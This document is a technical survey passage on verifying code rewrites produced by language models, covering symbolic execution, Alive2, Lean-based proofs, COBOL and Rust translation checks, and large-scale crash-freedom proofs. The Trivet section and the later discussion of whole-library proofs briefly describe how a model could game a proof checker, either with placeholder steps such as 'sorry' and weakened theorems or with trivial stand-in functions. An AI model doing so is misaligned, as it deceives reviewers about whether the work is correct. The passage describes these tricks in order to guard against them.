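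RustAssure represents each symbolic result as a graph of operations and counts the edits needed to turn one graph into the other. If no edits are needed, the results match. Bai and Palit chose this method over a solver because it was simpler to build, and they leave solvers to future work. The method can raise false alarms, since `x + x` and `2 * x` are equal but have different graphs. Rust also adds operations that widen numbers to more bits. The tool removes those it considers harmless before comparing, which could hide a real difference if it removes too many.

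The test set was five C projects with 176 functions and about 4,500 lines in total. The projects parse CSV files and web addresses, compress PNG images, handle bitmap images and process Unicode text.

| Model | Functions that compile | Outputs that match the C |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 158 (90%) | 237 of 328 (72%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 146 (83%) | 230 of 310 (74%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 124 (70%) | 180 of 253 (71%) |
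| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85 (48%) | 150 of 187 (80%) |

The last column counts output values, not functions. A function with four outputs counts four times, and one wrong output makes the whole function wrong, so GPT-4o's 72% doesn't mean that 72% of its functions were equivalent. Claude's higher percentage is based on far fewer functions. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't show how well current models translate.

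The comparison exposed 12 subtle bugs and 13 simple ones, such as functions with empty bodies. Some bugs appeared in the output of several models, and 20 translated functions contained a subtle one. In the CSV library, a C function sets a block size whenever it receives a valid pointer:

```
if (p) p->blk_size = size;                        // C
if p.blk_size != 0 { p.blk_size = size; }         // Rust
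```

GPT-4o replaced the test for a null pointer with a test of the old size, so the Rust code can never change a block size of 0. Symbolic execution exposes the error because the Rust path has the extra condition `p.blk_size != 0`.

Another bug affected a function that decodes Unicode characters. Given the invalid bytes C2 41 (in hexadecimal), the C code stores the first byte, C2, in an output parameter. The Rust code stores 02, a half-decoded value, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini left out the line that resets it. The library's tests miss this because, for invalid text, they check only the returned value. In a third case, models turned a C `switch` into a Rust `match`. A C `switch` continues into the next case unless a statement such as `break` stops it, but a `match` does not.

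Bai and Palit measured false alarms only on the CSV and Unicode projects. RustAssure flagged 59 functions there, of which 8 (14%) were correct. They attribute the false alarms to the way KLEE simplifies arrays. They also looked for missed bugs by reviewing the code and running the projects' tests, and found none. This result is encouraging but limited, because reviewers can overlook the subtle errors that the tool is needed to catch.

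The false alarm rate may be higher in the other projects. In the PNG compressor, 54 of GPT-4o's 162 outputs did not match the C code, but Bai and Palit list no subtle bugs in that translation, so the mismatches must be crude errors, false alarms or a mix.

A match is also weaker than a proof, because KLEE did not reach all the code. It covered 72% to 96% of the Rust instructions, depending on the project and the model. Checking one model's translation of one project took 1.5 to 15 hours on eight processor cores.

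Bai and Palit also ran a differential fuzzer, Fluorine, on the 20 functions with subtle bugs, and it detected the bug in only one. In 14 cases, it failed because it could not handle an argument's type. The comparison therefore shows the difficulty of passing data between C and Rust more than any weakness in fuzzing.

### BinDec: checking while decompiling

*BinDec* (Li, Zhang and Xu, 2026) applies symbolic execution to programs for RISC-V, a fairly new family of processors. Conventional decompilers take a long time to develop, so their support for new processors tends to lag. BinDec alternates between having a language model write readable code and checking that code with symbolic execution. The paper reports that BinDec's output is about as accurate as that of conventional decompilers and much easier to read.

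If that result holds for other programs, it is a real advance over cleaning up code without checking it. In Liu and colleagues' tests of other systems, language models made the output of conventional decompilers less accurate.

### Test inputs for COBOL translations

Symbolic execution is also useful when a full comparison is impractical. Hans and colleagues use it to choose test inputs for IBM's watsonx Code Assistant for Z, which translates COBOL into Java with a language model. The tool works on one *paragraph* (a labelled block of COBOL code) at a time.

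The tool first explores the COBOL paragraph symbolically, covering as many branches as it can, and uses the solver Z3 to find an input for each path. A debugger then runs the paragraph on a mainframe with those inputs and records the outputs. Finally, the tool writes Java tests that supply the same inputs and compare the results with the recorded outputs.

Developers often can't reach databases and other programs during testing, so the tool treats each response from them as another unknown input. One COBOL paragraph, which adds a customer to a database, has four paths, depending on a setting and on whether the database reports success. The solver picks a response for each path, the debugger inserts it in the COBOL run, and a stand-in for the database returns it in the Java test. When the code makes several calls, the stand-ins return the responses in the same order as in the COBOL run.

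The generated inputs covered every branch in 93% of 94,524 paragraphs from IBM's compiler tests. Most paragraphs took less than a second, and the slowest took about two minutes. In two demonstration applications, 43 of the 51 paragraphs with more than one path reached full coverage.

Hans and colleagues show results for ten translated paragraphs, nine of which passed all their tests. The tenth contained an altered loop condition:

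```
UNTIL WS-CNT > WS-LOOP-ITERATIONS OR WS-EXIT-EARLY = 'Y'          (COBOL)
while (wsCnt <= wsLoopIterations && wsExitEarly == 'N')           (Java)
```

The COBOL loop continues until the flag is `Y`, but the Java loop continues only while it is `N`. If the flag is blank, the COBOL loop continues and the Java loop stops. A person writing tests would probably try only `Y` and `N`. The solver did not favour `N` over other values, so it exposed the mistake.

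These tests can miss some differences. A COBOL program can respond differently to each database error code, but the Java code receives one general exception, so a test can't always make both versions follow the same path. The Java version may also turn a COBOL variable into a local one that a test can't read. One COBOL paragraph had 42 program outputs and sent 34 values to outside systems, but its Java tests contained only seven checks.

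A more basic limitation is that inputs covering every branch of the original can still miss the error at x = 100, as the inputs 50 and 150 do. The checker has to combine the paths of both versions to be sure of finding it. Hans and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot guarantee equivalence, but they also write that full path coverage validates it. That claim is too strong when each path is tested with only one input.

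Other COBOL projects generate tests differently. *SEDCoT* (2026) uses a conventional compiler to translate COBOL into equivalent code in the target language, so that existing symbolic execution tools can analyse it. It adds tests written by a language model because symbolic execution handles some constructs poorly. In *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (2026), Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues at American Express use agents to search for inputs that reach new branches. These inputs covered 92% of the branches in an internal program.

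*Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (Ferenczi, Bessonov and Chandrakanth R., 2026) used a similar method with a chronological record of each program's external operations. The method helped find and fix 61 defects, and the Java matched the COBOL in all 849 test cases.

### Too many paths

Each independent `if` doubles the number of paths, so a function with 30 of them has more than a billion. This is called *path explosion*. Dropping impossible paths helps only when the conditions are related.

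Hans and colleagues avoid the problem by covering branches instead of paths. Two runs can cover both branches of 30 independent `if` statements if every condition is true in one run and false in the other. That works for tests, but it can miss errors that occur only with a particular combination of branches.

Another remedy is to compare smaller pieces of code. RustAssure compares single functions, while *PEQcheck* (2021) compares only the segments that a refactoring changed and the variables that later code still needs. Comparing segments works less well when a model reorganises a whole function, because the checker may find no matching segments.

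### Loops and difficult arithmetic

A loop that runs n times, where n is unknown, has a separate path for every value of n. Tools usually stop after a fixed number of rounds, which makes the comparison a *bounded check*. Suppose a Java function adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, and a rewrite uses the formula `n * (n + 1) / 2`. A check limited to ten rounds finds no difference, but at n = 46,341 the product is too large for a 32-bit integer and wraps around to a negative number, although the sum would fit.

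*Non-linear arithmetic*, such as products of two unknowns, is also hard for solvers, as are functions such as tangent. No method can decide every formula that multiplies unknown whole numbers, so a solver may run indefinitely or stop without an answer.

Unknown functions help with both problems when the difficult code is the same in both versions. Differential symbolic execution, a method from 2008, replaces all unchanged code in this way. If both versions contain the same loop, the checker replaces it with x = U(x) and never has to count its rounds. But this discards information that a proof may need:

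```
def original(x):
    y = abs(x)
    return y

def rewrite(x):
    y = abs(x)
    return max(y, 0)
```

These two functions are equivalent because `abs(x)` is never negative. If U(x) replaces `abs(x)`, the solver can set U(x) = −1, and the versions then return −1 and 0, so a difference found this way may not be real.

ARDiff deals with this by restoring the real code one piece at a time and repeating the comparison each time. It chooses the piece with simple rules that give priority to code with few nested loops and little non-linear arithmetic. PASDA starts with all the real code and replaces parts of it with unknown functions only if that fails. It also compares the versions path by path, so one hard calculation need not block the result. In an example from Glock and colleagues, two functions return 1 and 2 for x ≤ 0 and different tangents for larger values. The solver cannot handle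 the tangents, but the different results for x ≤ 0 are enough to prove that the functions differ.

Glock and colleagues compared four methods on 141 pairs of short Java programs, of which 73 were equivalent and 68 were not. With an hour per pair, the methods proved the following:

| Method | Equivalent pairs proved | Different pairs proved |
|---|---|---|
| Differential symbolic execution | 30 of 73 | 21 of 68 |
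| Path by path, without unknown functions | 42 of 73 | 53 of 68 |
| ARDiff | 49 of 73 | 37 of 68 |
| PASDA | 51 of 73 | 53 of 68 |

None of the tools confused equivalent pairs with non-equivalent ones. Unknown functions mainly helped prove equivalence, while checking path by path mainly helped find differences. More time helped only a little, as PASDA settled 86 pairs in ten seconds and 104 in an hour.

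The programs averaged 53 lines and used only integers and decimal numbers, with no strings, arrays or recursion, so real code would be harder. The edits were also small. ARDiff and PASDA replace only code whose text is unchanged, but a language model may rename variables and rearrange every line. Giving the variables standard names in both versions before comparing them would recover some of the matches lost to renaming.

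### Floating point and concurrency

Computers store most decimal numbers in *floating point*, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds the rest. Some checkers treat these values as exact real numbers because that makes the formulas simpler. This can lead to a false acceptance. One example from Glock and colleagues contains two Java functions that they describe as equivalent. Leaving out the loops, which do nothing, the functions return:

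```
x + y + 1      // version 1
1 + x + y      // version 2
```

Here `x` is an integer and `y` is a 64-bit floating-point number. The two versions give the same result in exact arithmetic, but not in Java when x = 1 and y = 10¹⁶. In the first version, Java adds 1 to 10¹⁶ and rounds the sum back to 10¹⁶, then does the same with the second 1. In the second version, it adds 1 + 1 first and gets 10¹⁶ + 2, which it can store exactly.

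Solvers can model the rounding bit by bit, but that is much slower. If small rounding differences do not matter, the developer can instead check whether the results can differ by more than a chosen tolerance. In code that handles money, even a difference in the last digit may matter.

*Concurrent* programs run several threads at once, and their results can depend on the order of the steps. Two threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a comparison would have to consider them all on every path. PASDA assumes that both programs always give the same result for the same input, which rules out most such code. *Datalog-based Scalable Semantic Diffing of Concurrent Programs* (2018) describes a faster, approximate method. It finds the writes that could supply each read's value and reports combinations that only one version allows. This can reveal a missing lock, but it does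 not prove that two versions are equivalent.

### When finding no difference is a proof

A tool that reports no difference may have proved equivalence or checked only a handful of paths, so the report should state which paths it covered and how.

| Outcome | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Both versions, run on the solver's input, give different results | the rewrite is wrong on that input |
| No solution, with every path explored | equivalence on all permitted inputs |
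| No solution, with unknown functions in place of shared code | equivalence, if that code is pure |
| No solution, with loops stopped after ten rounds | equivalence on inputs that need at most ten rounds |
| All the generated tests pass | agreement on those test inputs |
| The tool or the solver runs out of time | nothing about the remaining paths |

Even the proof in the second row depends on an accurate description of both languages. *IRONPROOF*, for example, builds its own representation of the COBOL program and proves that the translation matches it. If that representation rounds a number incorrectly, the translation can be wrong even though the proof is valid.

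When PASDA has no proof but finds some matching paths and no sign of a difference, it labels the pair "maybe equivalent". With an hour per pair, it gave 27 pairs this label, and 8 of them (30%) were different. The label can help a developer decide which rewrites to examine first, but an automatic filter should treat it as *unresolved*.

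## Proving that two versions are equivalent

Compilers also rewrite programs, turning source code into fast machine code through a long series of changes. A mistake in any of these changes can alter what the program does. One defence is to prove that the compiler never makes such a mistake, but this takes years of expert work. In 1998, Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed *translation validation*, which requires less work. It checks each output against the input it came from instead of proving the compiler correct.

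There is little alternative to checking each rewrite by a language model, because nobody can prove that the model will rewrite every program correctly. A translation validator doesn't need information about how a rewrite was produced, so the tools that compiler developers built to check compiler output can also check a model's rewrites.

### How Alive2 checks a rewrite

Alive2, released in 2021, compares functions in LLVM IR, the intermediate form in which RustAssure compares C with Rust. LLVM's developers use Alive2 to vet new optimisations before they accept them. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, describe its method, which has three steps:

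1. Turn each version into one large formula, in which every number has a fixed count of bits. Replace each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body.
2. Ask a solver for an input on which the rewrite fails to refine the original.
3. Report a proof that holds within the limits set in step 1, a counterexample, or no verdict if the solver runs out of time or the code uses a feature that Alive2 doesn't support.

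Refinement lets a rewrite do anything where the original's behaviour is undefined. Its definition is more detailed here because LLVM has two kinds of undefined behaviour. Dividing by zero is *immediate* undefined behaviour, after which the program may do anything. Other operations, such as an addition that overflows despite being marked as never overflowing, produce *poison*, an invalid value that makes every result computed from it invalid too. A program can contain poison without harm, but branching on it is immediate undefined behaviour.

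| What the original does on an input | What the rewrite may do on that input |
|---|---|
| triggers immediate undefined behaviour | anything |
| returns poison | return poison or any other value, without triggering immediate undefined behaviour |
| returns an ordinary value | return the same value, without triggering immediate undefined behaviour |

The top row also lets a developer restrict which inputs are compared. To compare two versions only for positive x, the developer adds the assumption "x is positive" to the original. Breaking an assumption is immediate undefined behaviour in LLVM, so Alive2 accepts whatever the rewrite does for other values of x.

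### Why equality is the wrong test

Replacing `(x * 2) / 2` with `x` looks safe, and in ordinary arithmetic it is. A signed 8-bit number, however, can only hold values from −128 to 127. If multiplication wraps around, large values of x give a different result:

| x | x * 2 in 8 bits | (x * 2) / 2 | Rewrite returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 63 | 126 | 63 | 63 |
| 64 | −128 | −64 | 64 |
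| 100 | −56 | −28 | 100 |
| −65 | 126 | 63 | −65 |

The rewrite is wrong for 128 of the 256 possible inputs, and x = 64 is one of the counterexamples a solver might return.

Whether multiplication wraps around depends on a single word in the LLVM code:

```
%d = mul i8 %x, 2          ; wraps around on overflow
%d = mul nsw i8 %x, 2      ; gives poison on overflow
```

`nsw` stands for "no signed wrap". Clang, LLVM's C compiler, adds it to multiplications of signed integers because C leaves signed overflow undefined. Rust's `wrapping_mul` compiles to a multiplication without it.

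With `nsw`, the original returns poison for x = 64 instead of −64, because the multiplication gives poison and dividing poison by 2 gives poison too. According to the middle row of the table of permitted behaviour, the rewrite may then return any value, including 64. For x from −64 to 63, both versions return x. The rewrite therefore refines the original on all 256 inputs, and LLVM makes this replacement.

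A test for equality would reject replacing the `nsw` version of `(x * 2) / 2` with `x`, because at x = 64 the first returns poison and the second returns 64. Compilers would lose many useful optimisations if they required equality. Refinement allows this replacement but not the reverse, which would turn an ordinary result into poison. Anyone who uses a refinement checker therefore has to make sure that the original and the rewrite are the right way round.

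### Models that propose optimisations

A model can propose rewrites freely when a checker this strict rejects the wrong ones. Several systems work this way on *peephole optimisations*, which replace a few neighbouring instructions with more efficient ones. LPO, from 2026, uses a language model to find peephole optimisations that LLVM lacks and formal verification to confirm that they are correct.

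An optimisation discovered in one program often contains numbers that matter only there. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, present LPG, which turns such a case into a general rule. One of their examples starts with this replacement, where ⊕ is exclusive-or and & keeps the bits that both numbers have set:

((x ⊕ 173) & 94) ⊕ 57 → (x & 94) ⊕ 53

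The general rule works for any constants a, b and c:

((x ⊕ a) & b) ⊕ c → (x & b) ⊕ d, where d = (a & b) ⊕ c

The model proposes the rule, Alive2 checks it, and another tool estimates whether the new code is more efficient. When Alive2 finds a counterexample to a rule that replaces constants, LPG sends the counterexample back to the model for another attempt. With Gemini 3 Pro, LPG generalised 90 of 102 optimisations from real LLVM bug reports. It generalised 74 of the 81 that involved only integers, while Hydra, an older tool that searches for rules mechanically, generalised 35.

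Some of those successes may rest on weaker evidence, because if Alive2 runs out of time at this stage, LPG halves the bit width of the numbers and tries again, for example with 8 bits instead of 16. A proof for one width may not hold for a larger one. For example, replacing `x & 255` with `x` is correct for 8-bit numbers but wrong for 16-bit numbers. For some rules, LPG later checks every width up to 64 bits separately, which resolves this problem for those widths if all the checks finish.

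Agents can also write compiler optimisations, where a mistake does far more damage because it can affect every program compiled afterwards. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests this with PeepholeBench, a set of 19 tasks that LLVM's developers had already solved. Agents received the original bug reports and had to change LLVM's optimiser. The researchers then ran each changed optimiser on up to 1,000 small programs per task and used Alive2 to compare the code before and after optimisation.

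A result counted as valid if it was correct and no slower than the input. Between 97.0% and 98.5% of the agents' results were valid, compared with 98.4% of the human developers' changes. These figures make the agents look better than they are, because an optimiser that leaves a program unchanged also produces a valid result, and most of the test programs gave it little to improve. Even the human developers' changes sped up only 16% of the programs.

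The failures also differed in kind. All but one of the 288 invalid results from the human changes were slowdowns, and none changed what the program computed. Three of the four models did produce incorrect optimisations:

| Model | Tasks with an incorrect optimisation in at least one of three attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 of 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 of 19 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 7 of 19 |

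Stronger models have appeared since, so these counts may overstate the problem today. They also cover only code that Alive2 can handle, because Xu and colleagues left out cases without a clear verdict, as well as tasks where more than a tenth of the cases lacked one.

PeepholeBench also exposed a weakness in LLVM's own tests, which compare the optimised code with an expected text. One test adds up eight copies of a one-bit number. The sum is always 0, because an even total wraps around to 0 in one bit. The agents' optimisers returned 0 directly, but this better code failed the test because the expected text contained a longer calculation. Xu and colleagues proposed a fix to LLVM, which its developers accepted.

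### Proofs about assembly

In the experiment with handwritten assembly, Ueyama and Shinagawa gave GPT-6 Astra 5,446 blocks of code and asked for shorter versions. The model proposed one for 789 blocks and left the others unchanged. The solver's verdicts varied between programs:

| Program | Proposed | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved or not valid assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg (video) | 289 | 266 | 12 | 11 |
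| dav1d (video) | 197 | 173 | 16 | 8 |
| glibc (C library) | 145 | 143 | 2 | 0 |
| Linux (encryption and checksums) | 58 | 45 | 5 | 8 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 50 | 37 | 6 | 7 |
| libjpeg-turbo (images) | 28 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| GMP (large numbers) | 22 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 789 | 714 | 41 | 34 |

Of the 34 rewrites in the last column, 29 reached the 60-second limit. The column contains 14% of the proposals for Linux and OpenSSL, but only 3% of the others. Encryption code deliberately mixes its inputs thoroughly, which produces formulas that solvers handle badly. A longer limit might settle a few more cases, but raising the limit from one minute to five in Alive2 produced less than 5% more results.

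Together, the 714 proved rewrites removed 1,436 of the 12,186 instructions in their blocks, or 12%. Most were small savings, but a rewrite from a similar experiment shows how inventive a model can be. A routine in libjpeg-turbo doubles the width of an image by blending each sample s with its left neighbour l:

⌊(3s + l + 1) / 4⌋

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. Samples are 8-bit numbers, and 3s can be too large for 8 bits, so the original first converts everything to 16 bits. The model used an instruction that averages pairs of 8-bit numbers and applied the averaging twice:

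⌊(s + ⌊(s + l + 1) / 2⌋) / 2⌋

For s = 10 and l = 7, both formulas give 9. Replacing one formula with the other, along with a similar trick for the right neighbour, cut the block from 27 instructions to 13. A reviewer would need some time to see that the two formulas always agree, but the solver proved it automatically.

Ueyama and Shinagawa used the same kind of proof on their own description of the processor. Intel's manual describes many instructions using conditions, so a single instruction that processes 16 bytes at once can have 2¹⁶ paths. They asked a language model to rewrite their description without these conditions, and proved 509 equivalences to check its 138 changes. With the new description, symbolic execution finished in time for 92% of the blocks, up from 76%.

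The blocks in this experiment are 4 to 60 instructions long and contain no jumps, so they have no loops. They contain no floating-point arithmetic, which the processor description does not model. The high share of proofs is therefore weak evidence of how often a solver could decide whether a whole rewritten function is equivalent to the original.

### What a bounded check leaves out

Loops are the main obstacle for Alive2 and similar tools. Modern processors can add several numbers with one instruction, and *vectorising* a loop means rewriting it to use such instructions. Here is a sum and a rewrite that takes four elements at a time:

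```
unsigned sum(unsigned *a, int n) {          // original
    unsigned s = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        s += a[i];
    return s;
}

unsigned sum(unsigned *a, int n) {          // rewrite
    unsigned s = 0;
    int i = 0;
    if (n < 4) {
        for (; i < n; i++)
            s += a[i];
        return s;
    }
    for (; i <= n - 4; i += 4)
        s += a[i] + a[i+1] + a[i+2] + a[i+3];
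    return s;
}
```

The rewrite treats short arrays separately, but it forgets the elements left over after the last group of four. If every element is 1, the two versions return:

| Length | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 |

If a bounded check finds no difference between two versions on arrays of up to four elements, it proves that they agree for every possible content of those arrays, which is billions of cases. It would still miss an error that shows up with five elements. Tests with lengths such as 8, 64 and 1,024 would miss it too.

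It is better to base the bound on the code. A loop that takes four elements at a time can leave up to three over, so the check should cover at least lengths 4 to 7. More generally, the bound should be large enough for the rewrite's main loop to run and leave a partial group. But each extra iteration makes the formula bigger, and for complicated loops the solver may run out of time before it reaches a useful bound.

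*VecTrans* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case of this kind, in which a system uses DeepSeek-V3, a model already available in 2024, to rearrange loops so that an ordinary compiler can vectorise them. The system runs unit tests on each rewrite, then compares the rewrite with the original in Alive2. Of 51 loops that compilers had failed to vectorise, it handled 24 correctly, at an average cost of about one cent per loop. The vectorised code ran 1.77 times as fast on average.

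One further rewrite passed both the tests and Alive2 but was wrong. In simplified form, it changed the code like this:

```
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {          // original
    if (d[i] < 0) return;
    a[i] += b[i] * c[i];
}

for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)            // rewrite
    if (d[i] < 0) return;
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    a[i] += b[i] * c[i];
```

The original updates `a` until it reaches a negative number in `d`. The rewrite searches all of `d` first and updates nothing if it finds one. The unit tests, which the model had written, used mostly positive numbers and missed the difference. Alive2 also missed it, which Zheng and colleagues blame on the tool's limit on loop iterations. The limit must have been very low, because two iterations are enough to expose the error. If `d` starts with 1 and −1, the original updates the first element of `a` and the rewrite doesn't.

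Despite this miss, Alive2 was useful. When Zheng and colleagues switched it off, the share of loops that the system vectorised correctly fell from 46% to 33%, presumably because the model no longer received counterexamples. Switching off the unit tests lowered the share to 25%. Tests work on code that is too complicated for Alive2, so they catch more errors overall.

LLM-Vectorizer, an earlier system that also relies on Alive2, has the model write the processor's vector instructions directly. When Zheng and colleagues reran it with DeepSeek-V3, it vectorised 29% of the loops. It did better than VecTrans on loops that search for a maximum or minimum, so neither approach is best for every loop.

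VERT, a system from 2024, applied bounded checks to translations into Rust. It first compiled the original program mechanically into Rust code that was faithful but hard to read. It then compared the language model's readable translation with that code, which avoided comparing programs in two different languages.

### Proofs that cover every length

A proof by *induction* can cover a loop no matter how many times it runs. It needs an *invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each iteration. For the vectorised sum, the invariant is that `s` equals the sum of the first `i` elements. This is true at the start, when `s` and `i` are both 0. Each iteration adds the next four elements to `s` and 4 to `i`, so the invariant still holds.

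When the loop stops, `i` is greater than `n - 4`, so up to three elements may remain. The original returns the sum of all `n` elements. To prove that the rewrite does the same, we would need `i` to equal `n`. That doesn't follow, so the proof fails at the loop's exit, where the code should have gone on to add the remaining elements. If the model adds a second loop for them, `i` equals `n` when that loop ends, and the proof works for arrays of every length.

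Solvers are poor at finding invariants. In *proof assistants* such as Lean and Rocq, users supply the invariants themselves and write proofs as a kind of program. A small part of the proof assistant, called the *kernel*, checks every step. The proofs are often ten times as long as the code, so until recently few projects had the time to write them. Language models can now write many of these proofs, and the kernel rejects any that are wrong.

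Trivet, the system that Liao and colleagues built for LLVM, combines GPT-5.5 with Lean. It works on a proof and a counterexample at the same time:

1. An ordinary program, not the model, writes the theorem that the rewrite refines the original. It also splits the proof into cases and proves the routine ones, such as those where the original has undefined behaviour.
2. The model fills in the remaining gaps. If Lean rejects an attempt, the model sees the error messages and tries again.
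3. Meanwhile, the model proposes up to five counterexamples. For each one, Trivet builds a proof that the rewrite fails on that input, and Lean checks it.
4. The first accepted proof decides the verdict. If there is none, the rewrite stays unresolved.

A model could write a proof that passes without proving the intended theorem, for example by using Lean's `sorry` in place of a missing step or by changing the theorem into an easier one. Trivet therefore rejects any proof of correctness that contains placeholders like `sorry`, adds assumptions, or changes the theorem or the two programs.

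In one example, the original divides n by a and then counts how often it can subtract b from the result. The rewrite does everything in a single division:

```
x = n / a;  q = 0;                     // original
while (x >= b) { x = x - b;  q = q + 1; }
return q;

return n / (a * b);                    // rewrite
```

All the numbers are unsigned, and the original assumes that `a * b` is not zero and does not overflow. The model's invariant is that q + ⌊x / b⌋ always equals the rewrite's result. With n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, that result is 8:

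| Rounds completed | x | q | q + ⌊x / 4⌋ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 29 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 25 | 2 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

Each round lowers ⌊x / b⌋ by 1 and raises q by 1, so their sum stays the same. At the end x is smaller than b, so ⌊x / b⌋ is zero and q is the answer. A bounded check could cover only a few of the billions of rounds the loop may need.

Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 148 changes to LLVM code, half correct and half incorrect, with a two-hour limit for each. They ran Alive2 on the cases it can fully check, which have no loops and use fixed-size numbers.

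| Type of change | Trivet | Alive2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no loops, fixed size | 30 of 30 proved | 20 of 30 proved |
| Incorrect, no loops, fixed size | 30 of 30 refuted | 29 of 30 refuted |
| Correct, no loops, any size | 30 of 30 proved | cannot check |
| Incorrect, no loops, any size | 30 of 30 refuted | cannot check |
| Correct, with a loop | 14 of 14 proved | bounded checks only |
| Incorrect, with a loop | 13 of 14 refuted | bounded checks only |

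The comparison is harder for Alive2 than everyday use would be, because the researchers deliberately chose half of the fixed-size cases from those that it cannot settle within ten seconds. Some of these cases look easy, such as proving that (x / y) * y is never greater than x for unsigned numbers, which is true because division rounds down. Alive2 could not prove this for 32-bit numbers in two hours, because its solver breaks multiplication and division into operations on single bits. Trivet proved it in under six minutes by reasoning about the numbers as integers.

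In the one case that Trivet left unresolved, the rewrite replaces a loop that adds up n copies of x with `x * n`. The two versions agree for all ordinary numbers, but if n is 0 and x is poison, the loop never runs and the original returns 0, while the multiplication returns poison. None of the model's five counterexamples covered this combination.

Trivet takes more time and money than a solver. On code without loops, a proof took 11 minutes on average and a refutation took one minute. At September 2026 prices, the model cost about $1.47 per proof and $0.08 per counterexample for this code, and about $2.93 per proof for code with a loop. When the model wrote whole proofs on its own, the average for code without loops rose to $13.23, and 13 of the 60 proofs failed. Alive2 needs less than a second for an easy case, so it makes sense to try it first and keep Trivet for the cases Alive2 cannot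 settle.

So far, Trivet handles only integers, and it handles loops only if they have a simple form and the rewrite replaces them with loop-free code. It could not check the vectorised sum, which reads from memory and still contains a loop.

### Proofs about whole libraries

Much larger proofs have become possible for some claims other than equivalence. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the verification company Theorem, in which the model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzz-tests widely used software.

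These fuzz tests look for crashes instead of comparing two versions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic and Theorem turned them into theorems about all inputs under 64 MB. The theorems establish that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

The proofs are enormous, as the title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, indicates. The Russian news site OpenNET reports an average of about 600,000 lines of Rocq for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction (*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). The work also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat.

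These proofs show only that code never crashes, not that two versions are equivalent. A function that subtracts 5 when `x > 100` and one that does so when `x >= 100` both run without crashing, but they give different results when `x` is 100. A model could even replace a library with functions that return 0 for every input and still prove that they never crash.

However, a developer could adapt the same technique to prove equivalence by writing a test that runs the original and the rewrite on the same input and asserts that the results match. Proving that this assertion never fails would prove the two versions equivalent for all inputs under the size limit. This would probably be harder than proving that nothing crashes, since the proof must account for what both versions compute.

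Another method is to prove that a program matches a written standard. OpenNET reports that Claude did this for the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib. If a standard determines every output, two programs that both match it are equivalent. Few programs have such a standard, so most checks compare the rewrite with the original code instead.

### What a proof takes on trust

Every proof depends on unproved assumptions. A comparison of LLVM code assumes that the compiler correctly translates the source code into LLVM code and then into machine code. Checking the machine code itself avoids this assumption. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives this as a main reason for proving properties of finished x86 programs. Checking machine code also makes the method independent of the programming language, but the proof then needs an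 accurate description of the processor.

| Method | What it compares or checks | What must be right for the proof to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Alive2 | LLVM code | its description of LLVM, the solver and the compiler |
| Ueyama and Shinagawa's check | x86 machine code | the processor description, the symbolic execution tool, the solver and the list of registers to compare |
| Trivet | LLVM code | the description of LLVM in Lean, Lean's kernel and the compiler |
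| Anthropic's proofs | RISC-V machine code | the descriptions of the processor and of Linux, Rocq's kernel and the theorems derived from the fuzz tests |

The kernels of Lean and Rocq are small and many people have examined them, but the descriptions of languages and processors are much larger and more likely to contain mistakes. Ueyama and Shinagawa's description has about 28,000 lines, and booting Linux and other operating systems on it exposed errors that more than 139,000 single-instruction tests had missed.

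The theorem can also be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that a checked proof covers only its own model of the program and its own specification. In one case they discuss, Claude Opus 5.5 converted an Anthropic software kit into Lean and produced 16 sets of bug fixes. The bugs were real, but a proof about the Lean version applies to the actual software only if the two behave alike. The Lean version is also a language model's rewrite, so someone has to check it against the original.

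A proof of 600,000 lines is too long for anyone to read, but reading it is unnecessary if the kernel that checks it is trustworthy. A reviewer should instead read the theorem, which is far shorter, and check that it is about the right two programs, covers the inputs users will supply, and compares every result that matters.

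## Rejecting, repairing or falling back after a failed check

Once a checker has compared a rewrite with the original, a developer can accept the rewrite, return it to the model for repair, keep the original, or ask a person to decide. The choice depends mainly on the verdict:

| Result of the check | Usual response |
|---|---|
| Proof of equivalence on the permitted inputs | accept the rewrite |
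| The rewrite breaks a type rule or another static rule | return the rule and the faulty line to the model |
| The versions give different results when run on a counterexample | return the input and both results to the model |
| Running the code does not confirm the counterexample | hold back the rewrite and look for a mistake in the checker |
| Unresolved | keep the original |
| The rewrite still fails after a few repairs | keep the original, or ask a person if the original cannot stay |

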